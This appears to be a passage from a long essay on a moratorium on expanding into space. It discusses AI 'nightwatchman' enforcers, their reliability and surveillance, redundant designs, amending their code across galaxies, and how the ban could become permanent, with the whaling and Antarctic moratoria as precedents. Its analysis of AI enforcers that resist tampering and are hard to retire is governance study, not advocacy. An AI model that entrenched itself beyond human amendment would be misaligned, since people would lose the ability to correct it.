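The enforcers would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and all time, to be well below one. Assuming 100 billion stars per Milky Way's worth of matter, the reachable universe has about 2 × 10²¹ star systems. If each had one nightwatchman with a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of ever failing, about 2,000 would fail.

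### Amending the code from a distance

The proposal lets legitimate authorities, whoever they turn out to be, update the code after launch. A vote might add a prohibition, or scientists might discover a new way to destroy the universe and warn every nightwatchman. Forethought notes that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to Andromeda takes about 2.5 million years, or ten million times as long.

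Suppose the code requires a joint vote of both galaxies. Voters in the Milky Way approve a new prohibition and send the proposal and their result to Andromeda. The message arrives 2.5 million years later, and the settlers there hold their own vote and can apply the rule at once if it passes. The Milky Way's voters learn the outcome five million years after their own vote. They could avoid that wait by legislating for both galaxies, but the rule would reach Andromeda no sooner, and the settlers there would have no say in it. A warning about a dangerous experiment would also take 2.5 million years to arrive, and someone in Andromeda could run the experiment before then.

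The two galaxies could also pass contradictory amendments. Each would then enforce its own for up to 2.5 million years before hearing of the conflict, so the original code would have to specify which one prevailed. A nightwatchman would also have to tell a genuine amendment from a forgery without checking with anyone at home. Forgers would have a strong incentive to try, because a single convincing message could change the policy of every nightwatchman that received it.

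Eventually, amendments would stop arriving at all. Because space is expanding, a signal sent a billion years after launch could not reach about a sixth of the galaxies that a signal sent at launch could reach. Settlers in those galaxies would have to keep whatever code they already had.

These delays are mostly reasons to get the code right before launch, but distance also leaves some time to deliberate afterwards. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed takes about 25,000 years longer to reach Andromeda than a radio signal does. People could launch the probe, deliberate for almost 25,000 years, and still get their instructions to Andromeda before the probe arrived. For the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, the margin is only about two weeks. A nightwatchman could carry orders to build only a receiver until instructions arrived from home, much like the probes with radio telescopes that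 MacAskill has discussed.

This would suit a staged release that began with the most distant galaxies. The interim code would be very short, but it would need a default in case no instructions came or two rival governments each sent their own. Whoever controlled the transmitter at home would control a large part of the universe, so people might fight over the transmitter for 25,000 years.

### One design or several

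If every nightwatchman were a copy of the same program, a single bug would leave every settlement unprotected. Using several designs would avoid this, but Forethought points out that each added design raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, for example, the chance that at least one of ten designs had such a flaw would be about 10%.

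| Arrangement | Chance that at least some colonies are unprotected | Chance that every colony is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, one for each colony to use | 9.6% | 10⁻¹⁸ % |
| The same three designs in every colony, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The better arrangement depends on how far the harm could spread. If one unprotected colony could destroy the universe, ten designs would be almost ten times as dangerous as one. If it could harm only its own inhabitants, the average share of colonies affected would be 1% under either arrangement, and using ten designs would almost guarantee that most colonies were safe.

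Putting three designs on every probe and letting any two overrule the third protects well against both dangers. Aircraft makers use a similar arrangement for flight computers. The calculation fails if the designs share flaws, which is quite likely if the same superintelligence wrote all three.

### Surveillance and guarantees

The rules would require different amounts of surveillance. Launchers for near-light-speed probes need heavy industry, and equipment for destroying the universe may need much more, so a nightwatchman could probably detect both by monitoring large industrial sites. Cruelty might need only a data centre, so to enforce the rule against astronomical suffering, the nightwatchman would have to know what the settlers' computers were running.

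Forethought accepts that this conflicts with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. It argues that enforcement should cover only the gravest harms, with stricter checks for some than for others. A few people evading galactic taxes would not matter much, but the checks against vacuum decay would have to be almost perfect. In the discussion of the night-watchman post, one participant suggested using AI inspectors that report on a single kind of threat and then have their memories wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors. Another replied that people have good reason to distrust any promise to search for only one thing, and that whoever holds the power to search will be tempted to use it for other purposes.

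Forethought's optional sunset clause would switch the nightwatchmen off once galaxies could no longer affect one another. For our group of galaxies, that would take more than 100 billion years. On plausible cosmological theories, most lives might still come after that, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance, but most people would also have no protection from torturers. Keeping the nightwatchmen on just to enforce the rule against cruelty would continue the surveillance, because that is the rule that requires them to look inside people's computers.

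Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers. It says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It hopes those guarantees could come partly from software mathematically proven to meet its specification. Such a proof seems achievable for the rule about copies, because programmers can specify what counts as a valid copy aboard a departing probe. Nobody can yet write such a specification for suffering, and proving that the nightwatchman applied a definition correctly would not show that the definition was right.

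A commenter on the original night-watchman post doubted that such guarantees are possible for any intelligent system. The commenter argued that every attempt to build AI from clear-cut rules has failed, and that the systems that do work follow instructions only with some probability. If that remains true of superintelligence, the plan would fail Forethought's own test.

### A code for settlers in 1787

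Under the Northwest Ordinance of July 1787, the United States opened the land between the Ohio River, the Mississippi and the Great Lakes to settlers. The ordinance contained six articles that were meant to be permanent and could be changed only by common consent. One banned slavery. Another promised that nobody would take the Indians' land without their consent, except in "just and lawful wars" authorised by Congress.

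Settlers and officials found ways around both the ban on slavery and the promise about land. The territory's first governor, Arthur St. Clair, decided that the ban did not free people already enslaved there. In 1805, lawmakers in the Indiana Territory let masters bring in enslaved people and hold them under labour contracts, some lasting 90 years. The promise about land fared worse. War followed, and by 1795 the defeated Indian nations had signed away most of what is now Ohio. The ban on slavery did help in the end. In 1824, Illinois voted 6,640 to 4,972 against a convention that would probably have legalised slavery.

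The Ordinance failed partly because it relied on officials who often sympathised with the settlers. A nightwatchman would remove that cause of failure, but not the other, which was the wording. "Slavery" must have seemed clear to the drafters, yet lawmakers devised a contract that amounted to slavery under another name. If a nightwatchman followed the letter of its code, settlers could evade it the same way. If it followed the spirit, it would have to decide for itself which new practices counted as slavery or torture, and its short code would grow into a body of law that nobody had approved.

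### What the drafters would have to settle first

Forethought does not expect to write the code soon. It would first require a nightwatchman on every probe, which may mean delaying launches until people have reflected enough to choose the design and the rules. Ending the moratorium would therefore still depend on deliberation, but only about which uses of a galaxy to forbid.

Even that could take a long time, as the AI Futures Project's trouble with defining torture suggests. Drafters could avoid the wait by starting with a code that is too strict. If they are unsure whether certain digital minds can suffer, they could ban them, because an amendment can later lift a mistaken ban, while an amendment correcting a mistaken permission may arrive after millions of years of suffering. However, a strict code could prevent a great deal of harmless life, and galaxies that amendments can no longer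 reach would be stuck with it. Drafters could make the doubtful bans expire in those galaxies after some period, but they would then be guessing the answers to the open questions in advance.

Questions about property are harder to postpone, because a nightwatchman cannot protect owners until it is settled who owns what. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, which drew the comparison with Russian vouchers, criticises unequal ownership. Nightwatchmen would make that inequality harder to undo, because nobody could overthrow them.

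The drafters could settle the allocation first, which would bring back all the bargaining over shares and vetoes. Or they could write a first code that protects only what settlers had built and the small area around it, with each nightwatchman keeping the rest of its galaxy closed until an allocation arrived from home. Launches could then begin before anyone had agreed who owned what. But settlers already there would have a strong claim to stay, so every government would want its own people on the first probes.

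## What each year of waiting costs

Even an early launch has to wait until somebody writes the code that the probes will carry. Meanwhile, the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, and stars burn fuel without anyone using the energy. Both losses are enormous in absolute terms but very small as a share of what remains.

### Galaxies and starlight

Groups of galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years. Beyond that distance, space grows too fast for light ever to cover the gap. The region within the limit contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

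The limit of what we could reach moves inwards by about one light year every year. The reachable volume depends on the cube of its radius, which is about 16.5 billion light years, so each year of waiting loses about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of it. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the total, around 50 million years would lose 1%, and a billion years would lose about a sixth, which Ord rounds up to 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach.

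Slower craft can reach fewer galaxies, but delay reduces that number by about the same proportion as it does for faster craft. A better engine could easily make up for a late start. Raising a probe's average speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would increase the volume it could reach by 2.7%, which is as much as is lost to the expansion of space in almost 150 million years.

Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes evidence against this from DESI, a survey mapping almost 50 million galaxies. The DESI team puts the chance that its result is a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that the team has misinterpreted it. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026)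 reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also suggests that dark energy is changing. However, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) mentions a result from this year that moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

If dark energy is weakening only a little, the universe's expansion will keep accelerating and Ord's conclusions will roughly hold. If it fades so far that the acceleration stops, there will be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a craft can reach, and a delay will mean losing even less. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse, which would give everybody a very distant deadline.

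The starlight lost by waiting would matter little if settlers learned to use the energy released by matter falling into black holes. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year of waiting wastes about a ten-billionth of the light it will ever give. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light.

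Settlers might choose to save their fuel for later, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy might do a trillion times as much computing, if anyone could build hardware that worked in such cold. Ord cites critics who doubt that waiting would help. In any case, settlers would have to reach the fuel before they could save it.

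In *Astronomical waste* (2013), Christiano estimated the yearly loss using little more than the age of the universe. He reasoned that something that has lasted ten billion years is unlikely to lose much more than a ten-billionth of its value in the next year. In a later discussion of his essay on competition and deliberation, he gave a more pessimistic figure of about a billionth per year. That is five times Ord's rate for galaxies, so it allows for other losses.

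### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Even a billionth of an enormous future is a large loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, measured the loss from delay in human lives. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, and assumed it has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If the people were digital minds running on computers powered by the stars, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

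Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, although this argument seems to call for as much haste as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically bring expansion forward by years or decades. A catastrophe that prevented expansion would lose all of those lives. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. One percentage point spread over ten million years is a billionth per year, the same as Christiano's later figure.

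The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now typically use Bostrom's phrase for the cost of failed or flawed expansion, although his paper's subtitle refers to delay.

Bostrom worried about catastrophes, including any outcome that permanently and drastically limits what humanity can achieve, even if everyone survives. A moratorium that never ended would be one. His argument therefore supports waiting if that makes expansion safer, but it also counts heavily against a ban that might become permanent.

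### A test for waiting

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Let *T* be the length of the moratorium in years, *r* the share of value that each year of delay loses, and *q* the chance that the moratorium never ends. Let *g* be the expected gain from making a better decision later, as a proportion of what expansion would be worth if it began now. Compared with launching now, waiting is worth

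(1 + *g*)(1 − *rT*)(1 − *q*) times as much.

When all these quantities are small, multiplying them together makes almost no difference, so waiting pays if

*g* > *rT* + *q*.

With *r* at a billionth, the costs of delay are as follows.

| Length of the wait | Value lost to delay | Chance of permanence that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.000002% | 1 in 50 million |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 |
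| 1 million years | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 million years | 1% | 1 in 100 |

A one-in-a-thousand risk that the moratorium becomes permanent is as bad as a million years of delay, the longest period of reflection MacAskill has suggested. For any moratorium that governments might negotiate, the risk of permanence (*q*) matters far more than the loss from delay (*rT*), unless *q* is extraordinarily small.

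A small gain can justify a long wait. If launching now has a 1% chance of leading to a mistake that halves the value of the future, and waiting would prevent the mistake, then *g* is about 0.5%. That would justify five million years of delay, but not a moratorium with a 1% chance of never ending. Preventing a race could add to the gain. If the kind of race Forethought describes burned 1% of everything within reach, preventing it would justify ten million years of delay.

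The test can also show when people should stop waiting. Suppose the first century of thought improves the expected outcome by 1%, and each later century adds half as much as the one before. If the only loss from waiting were the galaxies that move out of reach, people should go on thinking for 17 centuries. If each century also added a 0.1% chance that the moratorium would become permanent, they should stop after four, and that risk alone would give the same answer.

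### Who would reject the assumptions

The test assumes that twice the resources can produce twice the value. Many people would disagree, especially those who care about variety, since the billionth galaxy may add little to what the first million offered. Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what matters keeps growing with resources.

Diminishing returns reduce the loss from delay more than they reduce the loss from staying in the solar system forever. The Sun's total output is about 13 tenfold increases above humanity's present power use, and the starlight of the reachable universe, which Ord puts at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, is about 33 above it. If each tenfold increase adds the same value, staying forever would lose about 60% of the possible gain. A year's delay, which puts about a billionth of the galaxies out of reach, would lose less than a seventieth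 of a billionth of that gain. A one-in-a-thousand risk of staying forever would therefore be as bad as 46 million years of delay.

The test also counts a benefit equally whenever it arrives. Economists usually discount future benefits when they assess public projects, but utilitarians commonly refuse to discount well-being. Bostrom thinks his argument could still hold with some discounting, but here even a discount rate of one in a million per year would be a thousand times *r*. At 1% a year, waiting a century would reduce the value by 63%.

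At a discount rate of 1% a year, only the nearest stars would be worth hurrying to reach. Discounting over the length of a journey to Andromeda would divide the value of arriving by a number almost 11,000 digits long, so anyone who applied that rate would have no reason to care about distant galaxies.

One can also give the far future less weight because it is hard to predict. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the objection that, for this reason, near-term considerations settle most of what people ought to do. If every allocation would break down within a few thousand years, whatever its makers intended, a better one would gain very little and *g* would be close to zero. The objection's strength depends on whether early claims would be permanent, and nobody has shown that they would be.

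The remaining assumption is that a permanent moratorium would lose nearly all value. This follows if value is proportional to resources, because the Sun is one star among at least 10²¹. Phil Torres and others who fear that expansion would bring wars or vast suffering reject this assumption, so they should treat *q* as a benefit.

The assumption also fails on a "person-affecting" view of ethics, which holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, no one loses anything when a life never begins, so a permanent ban would matter only because of what it denied the people living under it.

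### People who die or go without

People who take a person-affecting view may care much more about speed, since those alive today could die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom recognised this in 2003, and thought there was at least a small chance that some people then alive would live to share in the settlement of space, perhaps with greatly expanded minds and lifespans. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that people would go on dying of old age.

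A little over 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If only resources from other stars could save them, the loss from a year's delay would be more than seven million times as large as the test assumes.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that, for existing people, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The argument is much weaker against an expansion moratorium, because the ban would begin after superintelligence had arrived, and treating ageing would not require access to other galaxies. No one would have to stay poor for lack of energy either. Shared equally among today's population, the Sun's output would give each person about a quarter as much power as all the sunlight that reaches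 Earth.

Waiting would still deprive some people of something they badly wanted. A persecuted religious group, for instance, might want to live where no existing government could follow. A fifty-year wait would be most of a lifetime for its members, even though the universe would lose only a twenty-millionth of its value in that time.

A ban that also covered the solar system would require the living to give up far more. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that leaving unclaimed space resources alone would make industrial growth stop at a level about a billion times lower. People could reasonably accept that limit for a few years, but over a century it might deprive them of a great deal.

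### Growth inside the solar system

A moratorium that leaves the solar system open also limits growth, and fast growth could reach that limit quickly. Ord gives the sunlight reaching Earth as 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's whole output as 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which is two billion times as much. Humanity currently uses about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth, so its energy use would have to double about 13 times to match that sunlight, and about 31 more times to match the Sun's whole output.

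| Growth in power use | Today's use to all the sunlight reaching Earth | From there to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 310 years | 725 years |
| One doubling a year | 13 years | 31 years |
| One doubling every six months | 7 years | 15 years |

The last row uses a pace that MacAskill describes as highly destabilising for governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade and then cause explosive industrial growth, so they would not consider the faster rows far-fetched.

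Industry could go somewhat beyond the Sun's output by burning fuel faster than the Sun does, or by doing more with each watt, but a thousandfold improvement adds only ten doublings. Once growth stopped, any group that wanted more power would have to take it from another. The test leaves out this problem, which could be serious, because people fighting over sunlight would struggle to think about the distant future. They could reduce the danger by agreeing on shares of the Sun's output while there was still plenty.

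Lifting the moratorium would not solve the problem for long. About 2,000 stars lie within 50 light years. Even if each gave as much power as the Sun, and settlers could use it as soon as they arrived, 50 years of expansion at almost light speed would allow only 11 more doublings, while an economy that doubled every year would need 50. If the economy grew at 3% a year, expansion could keep up for about five centuries. Governments might still press for launches as the solar system filled up, since even a few dozen stars would give one of them a decisive advantage over rivals with only a share of the Sun.

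## Whether the moratorium might never end

Pressure to expand might not be enough to end the moratorium. By the test for waiting, a one-in-a-thousand chance that it becomes permanent is as bad as a million years of delay, so even unlikely routes to permanence matter. The moratorium could become permanent without anyone planning it, because lifting it takes a decision that people may never make.

### Conditions that nobody can verify

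Suppose the treaty lifts the ban once the chance that expansion will cause a catastrophe is below one in a million per year. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *N* years without an accident, you can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/*N*. Expansion would therefore have to continue for about three million years without a catastrophe to show that it was safe enough. Because the moratorium forbids expansion, that record could not begin while the ban was in force.

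A more cautious treaty would be even harder to satisfy. Stars will shine for about 100 trillion years, and keeping the total risk over that time below 0.1% would require a yearly risk of about 10⁻¹⁷. The stars would burn out long before a clean record could show that the risk was that low.

Engineers can certify some very small risks. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers show this by testing the parts and calculating the risk, rather than by flying a new model for three billion hours first. Those calculations draw on more than a century of flying, from which people have learned how the parts fail. A moratorium could permit a few trial missions by craft that cannot copy themselves, so that engineers gain some similar experience. Without trials, the enforcer would have to rely on theory, and a cautious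 government can always ask for the theory to be checked again.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

A party that is content with the moratorium, like C in the bargaining example, can hold up an agreement for as long as it likes. But a ban can survive even when almost everyone is willing to end it. Suppose that ten parties must all consent, and that each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is

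0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

With twenty parties, the chance is 12%. If the treaty required the consent of all 193 UN members, each would have to be more than 99.6% likely to agree to give it an even chance of success.

Repeated votes make success much more likely if each vote is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* votes succeeds is then 1 − 0.65ⁿ, or 88% for five votes and 99% for ten. But governments' votes are seldom independent. A country that refused on religious grounds in one decade will probably refuse on the same grounds in the next. Suppose each party has a 5% chance of being permanently opposed, and otherwise consents about 95% of the time. Each is still 90% likely to consent at the first vote, but there is a 40% chance that at least one will never consent, in which case no number of votes can lift the ban.

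Correlation between the parties has the opposite effect. If all ten relied on the same scientific report, for example, and always voted the same way, a single vote would have a 90% chance of success.

| How the parties decide | One vote | Five votes | Ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides afresh every time | 35% | 88% | 99% |
| Each has a 5% chance of being permanently opposed | 35% | 59% | 60% |
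| Nobody ever changes position | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| All vote alike, deciding afresh every time | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A lower threshold would help more than extra votes. If eight of the ten parties were enough and each decided independently, the first vote would have a 93% chance of success. The chance that permanent opponents could block the change would fall from 40% to about 1%. These figures assume that permanent opponents are scattered at random, but opponents who form a bloc can defeat a lower threshold too.

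### Growing used to a static world

Support for ending the moratorium could also fall while people waited. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson argued that the long reflection might never end for this reason. He began by observing that small local choices ordinarily add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. To postpone all such changes for centuries, people would need far more control over one another than they need to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks only what amounts to a world government could provide it.

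Living under a government that enforced the moratorium would change what people wanted. They would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as proper or even ideal. If ending the moratorium required a strong consensus, any small group that liked it could keep it going forever.

An expansion moratorium would need less control than the long reflection Hanson attacks, and it would not make the world static as long as the solar system's economy could still grow. But his point about habit still applies. After a few generations, nobody would remember when launches were legal, and the inspectors would have careers to protect.

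A modest drift in opinion could make the moratorium permanent. Suppose the ten parties vote once a generation, and each party's chance of consenting falls by ten percentage points between votes. The chance of unanimity is 35% at the first vote, 11% at the second, 3% at the third and negligible after that. The chance that any vote ever succeeds is about 44%. Opinion might instead move the other way, since people crowded around one star could become keener to leave it.

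Death has usually helped to end habits of this kind. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and successors with better ideas replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. But if technology ended ageing, the people who negotiated the moratorium might still be running it 10,000 years later. People might also be able to choose the preferences of their children and of the digital minds they create, or alter their own brains so that no evidence could change a favourite belief. Any of these changes would make permanent opposition more common.

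### Enforcement without a time limit

MacAskill also describes how AI could enforce a commitment indefinitely. The governments that sign a treaty train an AI to understand the text and aim to enforce it. They give the AI the power it needs, for example by building all their military and police robots to obey the treaty. They store copies of the AI in several places so that nobody can easily destroy them all. The working AI may change as it learns, so from time to time they reload the original and have it check that the working AI still has the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means.

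Many human rules lapse without being repealed. Officials die or lose interest, the police stop making arrests, and eventually nobody remembers what the rule was for. An AI of this kind would prevent this, so the moratorium would end only if somebody satisfied its end condition or used its amendment procedure.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an enforcer that would accept changes only through agreed procedures. Otherwise, the first power able to tamper with it could lift the ban only for itself. But this safeguard would also make mistakes harder to fix. If the procedure required the consent of a body that later ceased to exist, the enforcer might keep stopping launches even after everyone alive wanted to leave.

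A short ban could also become permanent by stages. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. If their chance of losing control were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, they would have about an 81% chance of keeping control forever. If the chance stayed at 10%, they would almost certainly lose control eventually. A group enforcing the moratorium could entrench itself in the same way, since a monopoly on launches would help it stay in power.

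### Ways to keep the ban temporary

The night-watchman post predicts no major lock-in, because the AI's mandate would be narrow. A narrow mandate limits how much else people would lose if they could never remove the enforcer, but it wouldn't shorten the moratorium, because stopping launches is part of the mandate.

The post's procedure for amending or retiring the AI would require a consensus of the world's major powers. That would bring back the problem of multiple vetoes, no matter how a treaty identified those powers. The author wants amendment to be difficult, which makes sense for retirement because a world without the AI might go back to war. But lifting the launch ban is a different decision, and a treaty could set a lower threshold for it while keeping the high one for retiring the AI.

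The moratorium could end even if its enforcer were permanent. One commenter on the post recommends a novel in which something like the night watchman stays in charge of the universe for good, and calls its world a favourite picture of a positive future.

The post also suggests that when a rule is ambiguous, the AI could simulate a specified panel of people and do what they would agree on. This might fix a broken procedure. For example, if the treaty named a body that had disappeared, the panel could work out a replacement. But somebody would have to choose the panel, and a panel modelled on the original negotiators would give people from the start of the moratorium a say in its end.

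The parties could address the risk of a permanent moratorium more directly by agreeing in advance on what happens if nobody acts. The simplest fallback is a sunset clause. Another is a default allocation that takes effect if the parties have not agreed on a better one within, say, a century. Parties that liked the fallback would hold out for it, as the bargaining model predicts, but the result would be an imperfect allocation rather than an endless ban.

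MacAskill recommended temporary commitments in another Forethought essay because of the prospect of AI enforcement, but the same technology could help keep them temporary. An AI enforcer that nobody can persuade to lift the ban early couldn't be persuaded to extend it either, provided the expiry date is in its original instructions. The fallback would also need protection from cancellation, or a majority that had grown comfortable with the ban could repeal the fallback the year before it took effect.

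### People who would welcome a permanent ban

Some people would think it a mistake to guarantee that the moratorium will end. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) argues that as settlers spread out, their descendants would evolve into many species with different minds, cultures and religions. They would find one another hard to understand and harder to trust, and no common government could keep the peace over such distances. Each civilisation would live in fear of the others, which might have weapons able to destroy whole galaxies. Some might run simulations in which billions of minds suffered. Torres concludes that colonising the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

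The political scientist Daniel Deudney reaches a similar conclusion in his book *Dark Skies* (2020), but the dangers he describes begin much closer to Earth. He counts long-range nuclear missiles, which travel through space, among the most important results of space technology so far. He also points out that anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth may be able to steer one towards it. Deudney would keep scientific missions and satellites that serve people on Earth, and give up colonisation for the foreseeable future. A moratorium that left the solar system open would therefore not address most of the dangers that worry him. It would suit Torres better, because Torres's argument depends largely on distance.

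The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He thinks interstellar war would rarely make sense, since defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come for, and undefended stars would be plentiful. He also doubts that anyone could build a galaxy-destroying weapon. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. Setting off vacuum decay might take far less energy, but Ćirković regards an unstable vacuum as pure speculation. The physicists surveyed on the question were more divided.

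Ćirković's most relevant objection to a long moratorium is that Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth. If diversity leads to war, we should fear it here too, because people with advanced technology could become just as different while living within easy reach of one another's weapons. Ćirković finds such suppression repugnant and blames the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity.

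Torres could answer that a common government can keep the peace among very different people on Earth, but that nobody could keep it between galaxies. This answers the logical point, but it relies on a government strong enough to keep everyone at home indefinitely. An enforcer with a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming corrupt each year would have a 1% chance of doing so within a century and a 63% chance within 10,000 years. People who want a permanent ban therefore need a much more trustworthy enforcer than people who want a fifty-year ban.

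Ćirković also argues that if humans stayed at home, they would leave the universe to any aliens who expanded. If Torres were right that expansion produces aggressive civilisations, Earth would be an easy target for them. Ćirković also cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a one-in-100-million chance each year of wiping out humanity, or about 1% over a million years. This risk is a good reason to leave Earth but a weak one to leave the solar system, because people with industry throughout the solar system could deflect asteroids or survive elsewhere.

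If people who agreed with Torres controlled a government, they could become veto players who would never consent to any allocation. Not everyone with similar fears would go that far. Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects colonisation to increase total suffering but advises against opposing other people's hopes of spreading into space. He would instead work to make an intergalactic future better if it happens. People with his views might consent to an allocation that strictly limited cruelty.

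### The whaling moratorium of 1982

Governments have already adopted a temporary ban that outlasted its review date by decades. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1986 season and required a comprehensive assessment of the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest". The full clause, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes, also required the whaling commission to consider changing the limits. It contained no provision for a failure to agree, so the limits stayed at zero.

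Under the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, most decisions need a simple majority, but changes to catch limits need three-quarters of the votes cast. This protects existing limits. Supporters of the whaling ban needed three-quarters of the votes to adopt it, but have since needed only a little over a quarter to keep it.

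Scientists did much of what the clause had asked for by developing a procedure for calculating safe catches, which the International Whaling Commission accepted. But in the commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the members reaffirmed that nobody should use the procedure until they had adopted a wider management scheme. In its 1999 annual report, the commission still insisted on completing several tasks, including a system of inspectors and observers, before it would consider catch limits above zero. The members never agreed on the scheme.

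Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 in June 2006 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary". Lifting the ban would have taken a three-quarters majority, or 49 of those 65 votes. An archived WWF page describes the membership as almost evenly divided, so neither side can reach that majority. Here the opponents of change form a bloc, and repeated votes have done little to weaken it.

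The purpose of the ban also changed. The 1946 convention was meant to enable "the orderly development of the whaling industry". In 2018 a majority of members said their task included the recovery of whale populations to pre-industrial levels, and they reaffirmed the moratorium. Many governments now object to killing any whales, however many there are. This resembles the change in attitudes that Hanson predicts, but public campaigns against whaling began before the moratorium, so living under the ban may not have caused the change.

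Attempts to lift the ban on commercial whaling continue. The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* describes one led by West and Central African countries with Antigua and Barbuda, which ended with members adopting a European Union resolution to strengthen the moratorium. In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda proposed another resolution to make commercial whaling possible again, but it was dropped on the last day of the meeting (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Opponents of whaling made no progress either. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that a proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary, under discussion since the 1990s, again failed to win the required majority.

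### The Antarctic mining ban of 1991

Governments spent most of the 1980s negotiating rules to allow mining in Antarctica under strict controls. They adopted a convention in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and it never took effect. In 1991 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty instead signed a protocol in Madrid that banned all mineral activity except scientific research.

The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. The protocol that contains it took effect in January 1998, and for the first fifty years any change to it needs the unanimous consent of the states with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty. After that, any of those states can call a review conference.

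The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the parties, which must include three-quarters of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991. Before the change takes effect, three-quarters of the current voting states must ratify it, including all of the original 26. If each of the 26 were independently 90% likely to ratify, the chance that all would do so would be about 6%. Any amendment that lifted the ban would also have to include a binding system for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

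The protocol provides only a narrow way to leave. If a review conference has adopted a change that has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and withdraw two years later. The United States had insisted on an exit of this kind. A government could not use it to leave before 2053, and could not use it at all if too few others supported changing the ban for a conference to adopt a change.

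The Antarctic protocol has faced little pressure so far, because ice about two kilometres thick covers most of the continent and minerals are cheaper to extract elsewhere. Its drafters wanted its mining ban to be hard to lift, whereas the whaling commission promised to reconsider its own ban. Both bans continue unless the parties agree to lift them.

### Leaving a treaty and leaving an enforcer's reach

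Governments that disliked the whaling ban had several ways around it. Under the convention, a new rule does not bind a member that objects to it within a fixed period. As NOAA Fisheries notes in *International Whaling Commission*, Norway objects to the moratorium and Iceland has a reservation, so both continue to hunt whales commercially. The convention also lets governments issue permits for scientific whaling on whatever conditions they choose. Japan used this exemption for decades and then left the convention in 2019. Leaving was easy, since a member that gives notice by 1 January can withdraw on 30 June.

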